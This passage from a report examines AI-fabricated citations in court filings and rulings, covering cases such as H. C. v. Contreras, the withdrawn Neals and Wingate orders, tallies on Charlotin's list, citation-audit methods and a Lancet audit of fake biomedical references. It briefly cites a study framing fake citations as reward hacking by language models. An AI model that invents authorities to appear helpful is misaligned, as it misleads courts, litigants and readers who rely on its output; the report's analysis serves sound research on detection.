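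Shahid pointed out the fakes in her appeal. Lynch ignored the point and filed a brief with 15 citations, seven of them invented and four irrelevant. She used one of the invented cases to ask for legal fees. The judges ordered her to pay Shahid $2,500, the most their rules allow.

The fake citations also helped Shahid get a new hearing. She had not supplied a transcript of the first hearing, and without one, appeal judges normally presume that the trial judge followed the law. Watkins held that an order that relied on two non-existent cases rebuts that presumption.

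A year later, the same court dealt with another such order in *Henry County Schools v. Grant*. Berman (2026), in *Trial Court's Order Contained Hallucinated Mistake*, reports that the plaintiffs' lawyer had drafted the order for the trial judge, and that the appeal judges called the result "regrettable". Some Georgia trial judges now have standing orders that cover proposed orders, which the parties draft for the judge to sign. On 11 July 2025, eleven days after *Shahid*, a Fulton County judge issued an order on AI that applies to both proposed orders and briefs, according to Ropes & Gray. A colleague's later order, *Standing Order Regarding Use of Artificial Intelligence and Certification of Citations* (Emadi, 2026), requires lawyers and self-represented litigants to certify the citations in both.

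A California judge adopted a fake case even after a warning. In *H. C. v. Contreras* (2026), a California Court of Appeal case, a mother sought a restraining order to protect her son from his father. After four days of evidence, the father's lawyer filed a closing brief that cited *Enrique M. v. Angelina V.* (2005) 15 Cal.App.5th 788. The mother's lawyer told the judge that no such case existed and that the brief misstated the law on abuse. The judge then denied the restraining order in a ruling that copied that part of the brief word for word, including a missing space after a section symbol. The only deliberate change was from "Bethany" to "Mother".

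A reader could spot the error in the reference without a database, because it placed a 2005 decision in the fifth series of California's law reports. The reports were still in their fourth series in 2011, the year of *Schimmel v. Levin*. The ruling's legal error was at least as serious. California law lists four kinds of abuse, any one of which is enough, but the ruling required one of them, fear of imminent serious injury.

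On 28 May 2026 the appeal judges reversed the ruling and sent the case to a different trial judge. They relied on the dog-custody case of Joan Pablo Torres Campos, which established that judges abuse their discretion when they rely "in material part" on fictional cases. In that case a court commissioner, who has since become a judge, approved the order that cited the fake cases, according to the Daily Journal's *Commissioner, now judge, approved order with fake AI case citations* (2026). Unlike Torres Campos, the mother in *Contreras* had objected at once.

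Charlotin's list attributes the error in *Contreras* to both the lawyer and the judge. But the appeal judges never mention AI, and they establish only copying on the trial judge's part. A policy on judges' use of AI would not have prevented that copying.

In *The tipsy coachman needs a sober map*, Mixon, a managing attorney at the California Court of Appeal, argues that fabricated authority in a ruling should mean automatic reversal, whether or not it affected the result. Mixon reasons that appeal judges can't review a decision that rests on nonexistent cases. An automatic rule would be easy to apply and would give trial judges a strong reason to check citations. But it could also force a family through a second four-day trial over one fake citation on a minor point, or reward a party whose own lawyer had supplied the fake. The "material part" test avoids the first problem, and the duty to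 object limits the second.

### Drafting with AI in chambers

On 23 July 2025 two federal judges withdrew rulings that their staff had prepared with AI. Neither judge had spotted the errors.

Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey had ruled on 30 June in a lawsuit by investors against CorMedix. The opinion was public for 22 days before the defendants' lawyers sent a letter listing its mistakes. Grassley (2025), who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, summarised the mistakes in a letter to Neals. The opinion attributed two quotations to the defendants that nobody had accused them of saying, and others to court decisions that did not contain them. It also described motions to dismiss as denied when judges had granted them. Neals withdrew the opinion the day after the lawyers' letter, and on 19 August he issued a new one denying the defendants' motion to dismiss.

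Judge Henry Wingate's order of 20 July temporarily blocked a Mississippi law restricting diversity programmes in public schools and universities. *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties* (Robinson, 2026) reports that the order listed 11 plaintiffs who had never been parties to the case, attributed four phrases to the law that it does not contain, and cited declarations from four people who appear nowhere in the record. Some of the supposed plaintiffs were real organisations, including the Mississippi Library Association, according to *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate* (Arrington, 2026). Both sides noticed the errors, according to the Clarke County Tribune's *Senate Judiciary Chairman wants answers*, and two days later the state asked for a correction, which the plaintiffs did not oppose. Checking the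 citations would not have exposed these mistakes, because they were about the case itself.

Wingate replaced the order with a corrected version that carried the original date, and he refused the state's request to put the first version back on the docket.

### What the judges told the Senate

Grassley wrote to both judges on 6 October 2025 and asked them to name each tool and its version, explain every error and describe their review process. Neals (2025) replied that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research, against the rules of both his chambers and the law school. His chambers' ban had been only verbal, and he has now put it in writing and tightened his review of drafts. Wingate (2025) replied that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, as a "foundational drafting assistant" to pull together public information from the docket. He now requires a second clerk to review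 every draft independently, and staff must print each cited case from Westlaw and attach it.

Both judges said that their chambers had posted an early draft by mistake, before the usual review. Their wording was nearly identical, including the sentence "It was a draft that should have never been docketed." The explanation may be true in both cases, but nobody tested it the way the judge in *Lexos* tested the lawyers' sworn answers. The letters from Neals and Wingate were unsworn, and neither letter gave a software version or explained the errors one by one, although Grassley had asked for both.

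Grassley published the replies in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use* and praised the judges for admitting their mistakes. His letter had wrongly complained that Neals's second opinion did not mention the first. Neals pointed to a footnote that acknowledged a "preliminary draft opinion". The footnote, as Neals quotes it, does not mention AI or any errors.

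Wingate's account has looked weaker since 22 October 2026, when the Fifth Circuit, ruling on the state's appeal, found that even his corrected order cited a decision that does not exist. The news site Mississippi Today had questioned that citation in July 2025, about three months before Wingate wrote to the Senate. Even if posting the wrong draft explains the first order, it can't explain a fake case in the corrected one.

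The Fifth Circuit cancelled the longer-lasting injunction Wingate had later issued and gave the case to another judge. It did not sanction Wingate, although it had fined Heather Hersh over her AI-drafted brief in *Fletcher*. The ruling mainly hurt the plaintiffs, who had not written the order, because Mississippi can enforce the law again while the case continues. The plaintiffs might have lost the injunction anyway, since the appeals judges also found that Wingate had misread Supreme Court decisions.

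### How many federal judges use AI

Researchers at Northwestern University ran the first random-sample survey of federal judges' use of AI. In late 2025 they emailed 502 of the country's 1,738 federal bankruptcy, magistrate, trial and appeal judges, and 112 (22.3%) replied (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, 2026). Of those, 61.6% said they had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work (LawNext, *Survey Finds Majority of Federal Judges Have Used AI in Their Work*, 2026), but only 22.4%, or about 25 judges, said they used AI weekly or daily (Northwestern University, *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools*, 2026).

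The low response rate makes the survey's estimate of AI use very uncertain. About 69 judges reported some use, and 390 didn't reply. If none of those 390 had used AI, the share in the whole sample would be 14%, and if all of them had, it would be 91%. The true share is probably far from both extremes, but judges who like the technology may have been more likely to answer. Bloomberg Government's *Most Federal Judges Have Used AI for Court Work, Study Finds* reports that only six appeal judges replied, so the survey shows almost nothing about AI use in the appeal courts.

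Judges also can't report what they don't know about. One in three respondents permitted or encouraged AI in their chambers, 20% formally prohibited it and nearly 18% discouraged it, according to Law360's *Majority Of Federal Judges Using AI For Work, Study Says*. Before July 2025, Neals could have answered that he prohibited it.

### Checks on lawyers and checks on judges

Federal judges face several checks, but few of them resemble what happens to a lawyer who files a false citation.

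| | Lawyer who files a false citation | Federal judge who issues one |
|---|---|---|
| Promise of accuracy | Rule 11 attaches one to the signature | No equivalent rule |
| Correction | Must ask the court or tell the opponent | Can replace the order |
| Inquiry | Show-cause order, sworn answers, hearing | An appeal, or questions from Congress |
| Money | Fines and the opponent's fees | None |
| Loss of the case | Disqualification | Reassignment by an appeals court |
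| Discipline | State bar | Misconduct complaint, which other judges decide |

Anyone can file a misconduct complaint against a federal judge. The judiciary can reprimand the judge or temporarily stop assigning them new cases, but it dismisses complaints that merely dispute a ruling. Only Congress can remove a judge.

A good reason not to fine judges for mistakes in their rulings is that they might then favour whichever side was more likely to complain. But that doesn't justify investigating their mistakes less thoroughly than lawyers' mistakes. Without threatening a penalty, an appeals court could ask a trial judge for the same details that judges demand from lawyers, such as which AI tool was used, what the prompts were and who reviewed the draft.

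### Rules for chambers

The federal judiciary issued interim guidance on AI to all judges and staff on 31 July 2025, eight days after the two withdrawals. According to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025), which runs the courts' administration, the guidance:

- cautions against delegating decisions to AI
- advises "extreme caution" on novel legal questions
- recommends that users independently verify everything AI produces
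- reminds them that they are accountable for the work
- suggests that courts define which tasks AI may be used for

The guidance is voluntary, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Courts Launch AI Task Force to Draft New Guidance*. The guidance asks judges only to consider whether to disclose their own use of AI, while some courts require lawyers to disclose theirs. Grassley has called for formal measures across the judiciary.

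Some states have gone further. The New York State Unified Court System has an interim policy that sets mandatory requirements for all its judges and employees, including for court work on personal devices. California's rule 10.430, adopted in July 2025, requires every state court that allows generative AI to have a policy making users take reasonable steps to verify its output. The policy must apply to judges, except when they are deciding cases. For that work, California has a separate advisory standard.

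Neals strengthened a ban on AI, though a ban had already failed in his chambers because he didn't know that the intern was using ChatGPT. Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025) reports that other judges and law professors think courts would gain more by embracing AI. Wingate's printing rule, by contrast, works whether or not anyone admits using AI, because nobody can print an invented case from Westlaw. It would not catch an invented plaintiff, so the second clerk also has to compare the draft with the court file. Reviewers can still accept an AI answer without checking it, a tendency that *Navigating AI in the Judiciary* (2025), a set of guidelines for judges, warns about and calls "automation bias".

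### Relying on the losing side

Courts depend on the parties to catch errors in rulings even more than errors in filings. A losing party has a strong reason to check, and Shahid, CorMedix's lawyers, the state of Mississippi and the mother's lawyer in *Contreras* each found the mistakes in a ruling against their side. But someone without a lawyer or a paid database may assume that a judge's citations are real, and when both sides miss a fake, as in Torres Campos's case, it can stay in the ruling until an appeal.

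Even a prompt objection can take a long time to succeed. The trial judge in *Contreras* issued a tentative ruling in December 2024, and the reversal came 17 months later. The reversal gave the mother another chance to seek protection for her son but did not grant it.

Checking a ruling before its release would avoid much of this, and citation software is better suited to that than to screening everyone's filings. A false alarm takes a clerk a few minutes to check in Westlaw, and the clerk should be reading the cited cases anyway. Neals and Wingate both already had such tools but said the drafts had skipped the check. A court could set its filing system to reject any opinion without a record of a completed check, which would stop a wrong draft from going out unnoticed.

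Courts could also keep the flawed version on the docket, clearly labeled. Neals and Wingate said they had removed theirs partly so that people without lawyers would not cite them, but a notice on every page would deal with that risk. The Fifth Circuit could read Wingate's first order only because the state had attached a copy to a later motion, and its judges called themselves "lucky" to have it.

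## Measuring whether the measures work

People who ask whether sanctions and AI rules are working usually start with the length of Charlotin's list. On 1 July 2025, the French news site Next counted 160 cases on the list. The later totals in this table come, in order, from Bloomberg Government, Charlotin's page, Demir and Robert.

| Date | Cases on the list |
|---|---|
| 1 July 2025 | 160 |
| Late December 2025 | 712 |
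| 30 May 2026 | 1,522 |
| October 2026 | 2,203 |
| 23 November 2026 | 2,334 |

A running total can't fall, so the number of new decisions in each quarter is a better guide to the trend. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third, and 117 for the fourth up to 23 November. These add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 from earlier years. About 90% of the decisions on the list in December dated from 2025. If about 90% of those 944 did too, 2025 averaged about 210 a quarter, so new cases roughly doubled going into 2026 and then stopped growing.

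It is less certain that the number of decisions per quarter has actually fallen, because many decisions reach the list late. The list had 712 cases in late December 2025, but by November 2026 it had 944 from before 2026, about a third more. If the second quarter's decisions were spread evenly, about 1,700 cases on the November list date from before June, when the list had only 1,522. The third quarter would need just 59 late additions to match the second. The fourth quarter's pace, equivalent to about 200 decisions over the full three months, is probably the least reliable figure.

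The number of Canadian decisions flagging non-existent cases was still rising quickly in the first half of 2026. *Fictitious case law a systemic problem in Canadian courts* (Macintosh Zheng, 2026) found seven in 2024, 80 in 2025 and 24 in the first ten weeks of 2026. The total then went from 111 to 186 by early July, so the pace rose from about two a week to more than four.

The British count also kept growing. *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations* (Lee, 2026) reported 76 confirmed or suspected cases on 3 September, and *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) reported 100 eight weeks later. Some of the 24 additions may be older decisions that came to light late, so British filers did not necessarily make more mistakes that autumn.

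### How a case gets onto the list

Charlotin includes a decision if the court discusses AI use more than in passing and finds or implies that a party relied on hallucinated material. An opponent's allegation is normally not enough. So an error is counted only if somebody notices it, the judge writes about it, the ruling is public, and Charlotin finds the ruling.

The last step depends on a few people. Of the 50 newest entries at the end of May 2026, nearly half credit an outside source. Jesse Schaefer supplied about a quarter of the 50. A source called Courtready supplied all six Canadian entries, and Christian Silva supplied several from Florida's appeals courts. If one of these contributors took a month off, the count could drop even if filers' behavior hadn't changed.

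Searches have a similar weakness. A writer at UNC Law Library tracked these cases with a Westlaw alert, which stopped working when Westlaw changed the wording of its notice about hallucinated citations. Macintosh Zheng searches for the phrases Canadian judges use when they can't verify an authority. Such searches miss any fake case that a judge ignores without comment.

The lists also count different things. Macintosh Zheng counts only non-existent cases, while Charlotin also includes real authorities that a filer misrepresented. In 29 of the 111 Canadian decisions up to 10 March, the court did not conclusively establish where the fictitious cases came from, so some may not have come from AI.

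Pressure from judges can raise the count too. UIC Law Library describes *Perez-Castillo v. Blanche*, in which roughly half the cases cited in an immigration brief either did not exist or did not come from the court the lawyer named. The appeal judges fined the lawyer $5,000, and at the hearing they asked the government's lawyer whether the government should have noticed. If questions like that make opponents check more carefully, more cases will reach the list even when filers make no more errors. The same problem affects Bloomberg Law's *More AI-Using Litigants Getting Caught Hallucinating* (2025), an analysis of court rulings that found a sevenfold increase in 2025, because it counted only people who got caught.

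Charlotin told Robert that there aren't that many cases, all things considered. That may well be right, since courts handle an enormous number of filings, but we can't tell from the list because nobody knows what share of all errors it includes.

### Why a rising count does not show that sanctions fail

It helps to write the count as a product of the things that drive it:

$$N = F \times a \times c \times h \times u \times d$$

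- *N* is the number of false citations that appear in recorded decisions.
- *F* is the number of filings.
- *a* is the share of filings that someone drafted with AI.
- *c* is the number of citations in each of those filings.
- *h* is the share of those citations that the model fabricated.
- *u* is the chance that the filer leaves a fabricated citation in, usually because nobody checked it.
- *d* is the chance that someone detects it and a judge mentions it in a decision.

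Dividing *N* by the average number of false citations per decision gives the number of cases. In Canada that average was at least 1.9, since the 111 decisions flagged at least 211 non-existent cases.

Sanctions and verification rules are mainly meant to reduce *u*, though they may also reduce *a* by discouraging some people from using AI. The other factors can all change for other reasons, and most of them have.

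There are more filings, at least from people without lawyers. Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, found that across about 2.8 million federal civil filings, the share of plaintiffs without a lawyer rose from 11.33% before generative AI to 16.94% after it. These litigants are also more active once a case begins. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, found that by mid-2025 the number of docket entries per court in the first 180 days of self-represented cases was 158% above its average before AI. Docket entries include court orders and hearing dates as well as filings, so this is only a rough measure of *F*.

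The share of documents drafted with AI has grown even faster. Shah and Levy ran an AI-text detector on a random sample of 1,600 federal complaints from 2019 to 2026. It flagged 1.0% of those from 2023 and 18.0% of those from early 2026. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* correctly notes that the accuracy study Shah and Levy cite did not test the detector on legal text. It also objects that such tools often flag human writing by mistake. But in a direct test on legal text, the detector flagged only one of 800 complaints from before the AI period, so false alarms are unlikely to explain most of the increase. The detector could still be missing a lot of AI writing, in which case 18% is too low.

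The Stanford study of state courts gives a higher figure for Santa Clara County, more than a third of the complaints it examined from 2026. According to Stanford HAI, the researchers calibrated their detectors using filings from Charlotin's list as known examples of AI writing. Those filings came from people who got caught, and careful users may edit their drafts until they look different. On lawyers' use of AI, Hicks cites a Law360 Pulse survey in which 96% of summer associates said they used it at work in 2026, up from 80% a year earlier.

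Nobody has measured *u* or *d*, so the example below uses invented values for them. Suppose a group of courts receives 100,000 filings a year. The shares of filings drafted with AI come from Shah and Levy's sample, and the fabrication rates come from Liu and colleagues' test of ChatGPT models. The other inputs are illustrative.

| | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Filings | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Share drafted with AI | 1% | 18% |
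| Citations per AI-drafted filing | 10 | 15 |
| Share of those citations fabricated | 25% | 6.57% |
| Chance the filer leaves a fabrication in | 50% | 20% |
| False citations that reach the court | 1,250 | about 3,550 |
| Chance of detection and mention | 2% | 2% |
| False citations recorded | 25 | about 71 |

In this example, filers have become much more careful, leaving in a fifth of the fabrications instead of half. The average AI-drafted filing now contains 0.2 false citations, down from 1.25. Yet the recorded number of false citations almost triples, because 18 times as many filings use AI. If courts also became twice as good at noticing and reporting the errors, the recorded number would reach about 142. Someone who saw only the last row would conclude that sanctions had failed.

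The problem has still grown for courts, since nearly three times as many false citations reach them. The count may be a reasonable measure of their workload even when it doesn't reliably show whether filers are checking their citations.

A falling count is just as hard to interpret. Recorded cases fell by 19% between the first and third quarters of 2026, but that isn't evidence that sanctions succeeded. If newer models had halved the fabrication rate in that time and nothing else had changed, cases should have fallen by about half. A drop of only 19% would mean that other factors, possibly including worse checking, had together made the count about 60% higher than it would otherwise have been. The decline would also reflect earlier behaviour, because a ruling often comes months after the filing.

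### What the test of eight ChatGPT models adds

The fabrication rate is the only factor researchers can measure without access to court files. Liu and colleagues gave eight ChatGPT models 92 prompts based on filings in which courts had found hallucinations.

The fabrication rate fell from about 25% to 1.23% by mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, an increase unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001). Newer models don't always fabricate less, so a court can't assume that the problem will disappear when filers upgrade.

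Newer models also put more citations in each document. The error rate fell by a factor of 3.8 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, so a GPT-5.1 document would need 3.8 times as many citations as a GPT-3.5 document to contain as many false ones. The real cases that newer models cite are more obscure. The median case cited by GPT-3.5 had more than 500 later citations, compared with 105 for the GPT-4o model that cited the least famous cases. Citing less famous cases could improve the arguments, because those cases may fit the facts more closely, but it also makes the brief more work to check.

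Liu and colleagues conclude that the problem is "not yet self-correcting", partly because the number of known filings with hallucinated citations keeps growing. But their chart plots the cumulative number, which would keep growing even if new cases became rare, and the quarterly figures for 2026 look more like a plateau. Their evidence about the models is stronger than their evidence about the filings.

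The test leaves out several things that matter to a court:

- It ignores real cases that the model misrepresents.
- It covers the default models for free users, while many lawyers use paid tools that search a legal database.
- It measures the first draft, before anyone has had the chance to check it.
- It stops at the end of 2025.

Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the original test on 2026 models. The closest evidence is Demir's test, which sometimes left the right holding out of a list of options. When it did, GPT-4o-mini, an older model, picked a wrong holding 85.6% of the time, compared with 37.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. That fits Charlotin's view that better models explain the drop in cases. But GLM 5.3 Flash, another recent model, picked a wrong holding about 62% of the time, and choosing from a list is a different task from drafting a brief. Rerunning the original test would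 take little work. If each of the 92 documents had 15 citations, one person spending a minute on each citation could look them all up in about 23 hours.

Automating those lookups could introduce a new error. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), an AI judge checked 31,980 citations from law, medicine and academic research. It settled 48.5% of the legal ones after a single lookup and classified 90.2% of those as real. These figures imply that about three quarters of its "real" verdicts on legal citations rested on one lookup. One lookup may confirm that a case with that name exists but not that the volume and page are right. If a tenth of those single-lookup "real" verdicts were wrong, the measured fabrication rate for law would be more than four percentage points too low.

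### Why people accept AI answers without checking

Lower fabrication rates could also make people check less, because they have less reason to doubt a tool that is usually right. Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave studied something similar in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026). They gave people reasoning puzzles and access to a chatbot secretly set up to answer some correctly and others incorrectly. People with access to the chatbot did better than those working alone when it was right, and worse when it was wrong. Paying them for correct answers and telling them how they had done didn't remove the effect.

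The experiment's payments and feedback resemble what courts try to do with fines, but the feedback was immediate, whereas a lawyer who cites a fake case may hear about it months later or never. Lawyers writing briefs also have a professional duty to check and much more to lose than people solving puzzles. The experiment therefore gives a reason to doubt that incentives alone will work, but not an estimate of how well they work on lawyers.

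Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) describes March 2026 research on service workers who failed to validate AI-generated content, mainly because nobody was paying attention to the errors. If lawyers behave the same way, a court would gain more by visibly checking some citations than by rewording its warning. The deterrence calculation for fines leads to a similar conclusion, because a high chance of being caught can make up for a small penalty.

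Plenty of warnings have failed. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes an Alabama lawyer who learned that he had cited a made-up precedent, promised not to do it again, and then did. The litigant in *Lowrey v. City of Rio Rancho* received a second warning. But we can't tell from these examples how often warnings fail, because people who heed a warning don't return to the list. To find out, a researcher would need to check the later filings of everyone who was warned and compare them with those of similar people who weren't.

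Certificates of authenticity have a different weakness. Macintosh Zheng points out that self-represented litigants who don't know that AI invents cases will sign them in good faith. In 87 of the 111 Canadian decisions, people without lawyers submitted the fictitious cases. For many of them, a rule can reduce *u* only if it also warns them that AI invents cases.

### Comparing judges before and after an order

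To find out whether a standing order works, a researcher could compare judges who issued one with judges who did not. The researcher should check briefs directly and measure the share that cite an invented case. The number of recorded violations would be a poor measure, because a judge who has just issued an order on AI is probably looking harder for them.

Imagine that 3% of briefs before both groups of judges contained an invented case before the orders. A year later the share is 2.5% for judges with an order and 4% for judges without one. A simple before-and-after comparison would credit the orders with a reduction of half a percentage point. But errors rose by a point elsewhere, so the better estimate is

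$$(2.5 - 3) - (4 - 3) = -1.5 \text{ percentage points}$$

This assumes that errors would have risen equally in both groups without the orders. That assumption is easier to accept for judges in the same courthouse, where cases are usually assigned at random, than for judges in different states. But some lawyers appear before judges in both groups. If an order makes them check every brief they write, briefs improve in the comparison group too, and the study underestimates the benefit.

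The study would also need about 4,200 briefs from each group in each period, or nearly 17,000 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting this effect. A single judge doesn't receive that many, so a researcher would have to pool data from dozens of orders with different requirements. Judge Fuentes's withdrawal of his order in Illinois allows a test of what happens when an order is removed, but the sample would be far too small by itself.

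Florida's rule might be easier to study because it changed the requirements for the whole state on one day, 15 June 2026. But it replaced a mixture of local rules, so a study would compare the new wording with that mixture, not with having no rule.

### Auditing a random sample of filings

A random audit is simpler and would be useful even if no rule ever changed. Somebody draws briefs at random from a court's files and checks the citations, whether or not anyone has complained about them. If a share *p* of the *n* sampled briefs contains an invented case, the margin of error is about

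$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If 2% of briefs contain an invented case, a court could measure that share to within one percentage point with a random sample of 750 briefs, and to within half a point with 3,000. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 2% to 1% between two years, it would need about 2,300 briefs from each year. Even a small audit could rule out a severe problem, because if 300 random briefs contained no invented case, the court could be 95% confident that the share was below about 1%.

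The time an audit takes depends on which errors it covers. At 20 citations a brief and one minute per lookup, 3,000 briefs would take 1,000 hours. Software could do most of the lookups by first searching CourtListener, a free database. CourtListener lacks about one in ten real citations, so a person would have to look up the remaining 6,000 or so on Westlaw, which would take about 100 hours.

Misstated holdings take far longer to check. At 15 minutes a case, reading every case cited in 3,000 briefs would take 15,000 hours. Reading just one randomly chosen case from each brief would take 750 hours. That would estimate the share of citations that are wrong, though not the share of briefs with at least one error.

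Auditors should also check some briefs from before ChatGPT. Liu and colleagues found mistakes in briefs that predate language models, and without that baseline auditors would blame AI for every mistake, including those lawyers make without it.

The result would show how much courts miss. Suppose a court receives 50,000 briefs a year and the audit finds an invented case in 2% of those it samples, which implies about 1,000 bad briefs. If the court's rulings mention 20 of them, a bad brief has a 2% chance of leading to a public ruling. A judge could use that figure to decide how large a fine has to be to deter anyone, and a researcher could use it to correct the count on Charlotin's list.

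Nobody appears to have published such an audit of court filings, but it is clearly feasible, because researchers have done it for other errors. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, audited 188 debt cases in which a Los Angeles court had ruled against someone who didn't respond. In 4% of them, they found a defect that should have prevented the judgment, and in another 10% the amount should have been lower. The sample was small, so the true share of the most serious defects could be between about 2% and 8%. The court had missed these errors when it approved the judgments, and no list of published rulings would have revealed them.

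The nearest model for auditing citations comes from science. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) checked 111 million references in research papers and compared how many were nonexistent before and after language models came into wide use. Court filings are harder to collect, since federal courts charge by the page for records and state records are scattered. An audit could start with Shah and Levy's random sample of complaints, but it would need later briefs from the same lawsuits, because complaints mostly set out facts and cite few cases.

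### Estimating the errors that nobody caught

A court that can't afford an audit could estimate how many errors it misses from the overlap between the errors that two groups of people find. Biologists count fish the same way. They catch some, mark them, release them, and see how many fish in the next catch have marks.

Suppose opponents find invented cases in 60 briefs and law clerks, working separately, find them in 40. If 12 briefs are on both lists, the clerks caught 12 of the opponents' 60, or 20%. If they also caught 20% of all the bad briefs, the total is

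$$\frac{60 \times 40}{12} = 200$$

The two groups found 88 different briefs between them, so 112 escaped everyone.

The estimate is reliable only if the two searches are independent, and they usually aren't. When an opponent reports a fake case, the judge looks it up because of the report. To keep the searches independent, the clerks would have to record their own results before reading the opponent's response. Published rulings can't replace such a record because they often mention only whoever noticed the fake case first.

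Some fakes are also easier to spot than others, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. Say that 100 of the 200 bad briefs contain an obvious fake and 100 a subtle one. Opponents find 50 of the obvious ones and 10 of the subtle ones, while clerks find 35 and 5. The totals are still 60 and 40, but on average 18 briefs would be on both lists, and the formula would give 133 instead of 200. Separate estimates for obvious and subtle fakes would reduce this error. A court could also treat the result as a minimum, as long as the clerks had worked separately.

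No court seems to have tried this, and no well-known study compares judges before and after an order. The overlap method would be the easiest to start, because clerks already check some citations and opponents report some fabricated ones. The court would only have to log who found each fabrication and when.

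## What the approach needs elsewhere, tested on scientific publishing

Courts could start punishing AI-fabricated citations in 2023 without building anything new, because litigation already met six conditions:

1. Anyone can check the claim cheaply against an authoritative record. For a citation, that is a law report or a legal database.
2. Somebody has a motive to check. An opponent gains when the other side's authority turns out to be invented.
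3. A named person vouches for the work, in court by signing the filing.
4. The work is open to inspection. The opponent gets a copy of every brief, and the public can usually read it too.
5. An independent body can demand an explanation and punish.
6. That body publishes its findings.

Another profession could manage without some of these. But it does need the record, because otherwise the checker and the author have no way to settle a disagreement, as often happens with misstated holdings. It also needs someone to check citations, though a salary can motivate that person as well as a dispute can. A clerk told to look up every citation would probably have caught the fake ones that Joan Pablo Torres Campos's own lawyer missed in his dog-custody case. Finally, it needs a named person to hold responsible and a body that can penalize that person for errors.

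Openness and publication help, but the approach can work without them. Only the checker has to see the work, so a regulator could inspect confidential documents and fine people in private. If Judge Castel had sanctioned the lawyers in *Mata* without publishing his ruling, they would still have paid, but other lawyers would have missed the warning. The power to demand an explanation is useful but not quite essential. A court can strike a brief without learning where a false citation came from, though it then can't tell a careless lawyer from a dishonest one.

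Scientific publishing is a good test of this division because it has the record, the named authors and the openness, but no opponent who wants the paper to fail.

### References that nobody has to look up

A scientific paper ends with a list of the work it relies on. Many entries include an identifier, such as a DOI or a PubMed number, that leads to the cited paper. Free databases cover this literature well. Yin matched 95.1% of references to a real title with one automated search. Further searches, and setting aside entries that weren't academic works, left only 1.54% unmatched.

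Few people use those databases to check someone else's list. Peer reviewers, who assess a paper before publication, mainly want to know whether its methods and results are sound, and they gain nothing by finding a fake reference. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) adds that reviewers at large conferences get many papers on unfamiliar topics and can have their own submissions rejected if their reviews are late. Authors don't always check either. Tay, a university librarian, reports that 41.5% of the 97 researchers surveyed for *GhostCite* (2026), a study of citations in AI and security papers, said they copied ready-made reference entries without checking them.

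As a result, most invented references get through. Yin traced 2,241 preprints (papers posted online before peer review) from the biology server bioRxiv to their journal versions. Of the preprints' references that seemed not to exist, 85.3% remained in the journal versions. Moderators at arXiv, the main preprint server for physics, mathematics and computer science, let through an estimated 78.8% of invented references. They don't audit reference lists, but the papers they rejected for other reasons had 4.5 times the rate of invented references of those they accepted, which suggests that papers with invented references tend to have other faults too.

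### The Lancet audit

On 7 May 2026 *The Lancet* published an audit of biomedical papers by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and four colleagues. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) and other accounts describe how it worked:

1. The team collected about 2.5 million open-access papers published between January 2023 and 18 February 2026 from PubMed Central, a free archive. The papers contained about 126 million references, of which the team could verify 97.1 million through an identifier.
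2. Software fetched the database record for each identifier and compared it with what the paper said it was citing.
3. Filters, including a language model, removed mismatches that came from formatting, such as shortened titles.
4. The software searched for the remaining titles in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar.

Topaz and colleagues called a reference fabricated only if they could not find its title in any of those databases. If the work existed but the identifier led somewhere else, they counted it as an ordinary reference error. Charlotin's list, by comparison, includes misrepresented authorities.

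The system flagged 4,046 references as fabricated in 2,810 papers. Its precision was 91%, so perhaps 360 of those references are real. In one 2025 article on a type of urinary surgery, 18 of the 30 references checked were fake, each on the article's narrow subject and attributed to real urologists. That article was unusual, because 2,564 of the 2,810 papers had only one or two fabricated references.

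| Period | Papers with at least one fabricated reference | Fabricated references per 10,000 papers |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 | about 4 |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 | 51.3 (fourth quarter) |
| First seven weeks of 2026 | 1 in 277 | 56.9 |

The share of affected papers rose about tenfold from 2023 to early 2026. The number of fabricated references per paper rose a little faster, because affected papers now contain more of them. Most of the increase came after mid-2024. That timing fits the spread of chatbots, given the months a journal takes to publish, but Topaz and colleagues also mention paper mills (businesses that sell fraudulent manuscripts) and changes in which journals the archive includes. They did not try to establish who or what invented each reference.

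The audit almost certainly misses many fakes. According to Practical Neurology, it left out references without PubMed identifiers, and the team estimated precision but not recall. A model can easily produce a fake reference with no identifier, which the software would have skipped.

Yin's estimate suggests how large that gap could be. Yin treated the rise in unmatched titles since chatbots became common as hallucinated references. For PubMed Central, this came to 0.27% of references in August 2025. The papers in that sample had about 51 references each, so the rate is

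$$0.0027 \times 51 \times 10{,}000 \approx 1{,}400$$

hallucinated references per 10,000 papers. That is about 27 times what Topaz and colleagues found at the end of the year. Yin's figure could be too high if authors have started to cite more real works that the databases lack, but that seems unlikely to explain most of the difference. Publishing can measure its error rate, which no court has done, but the answer still depends heavily on what the researchers decide to count.

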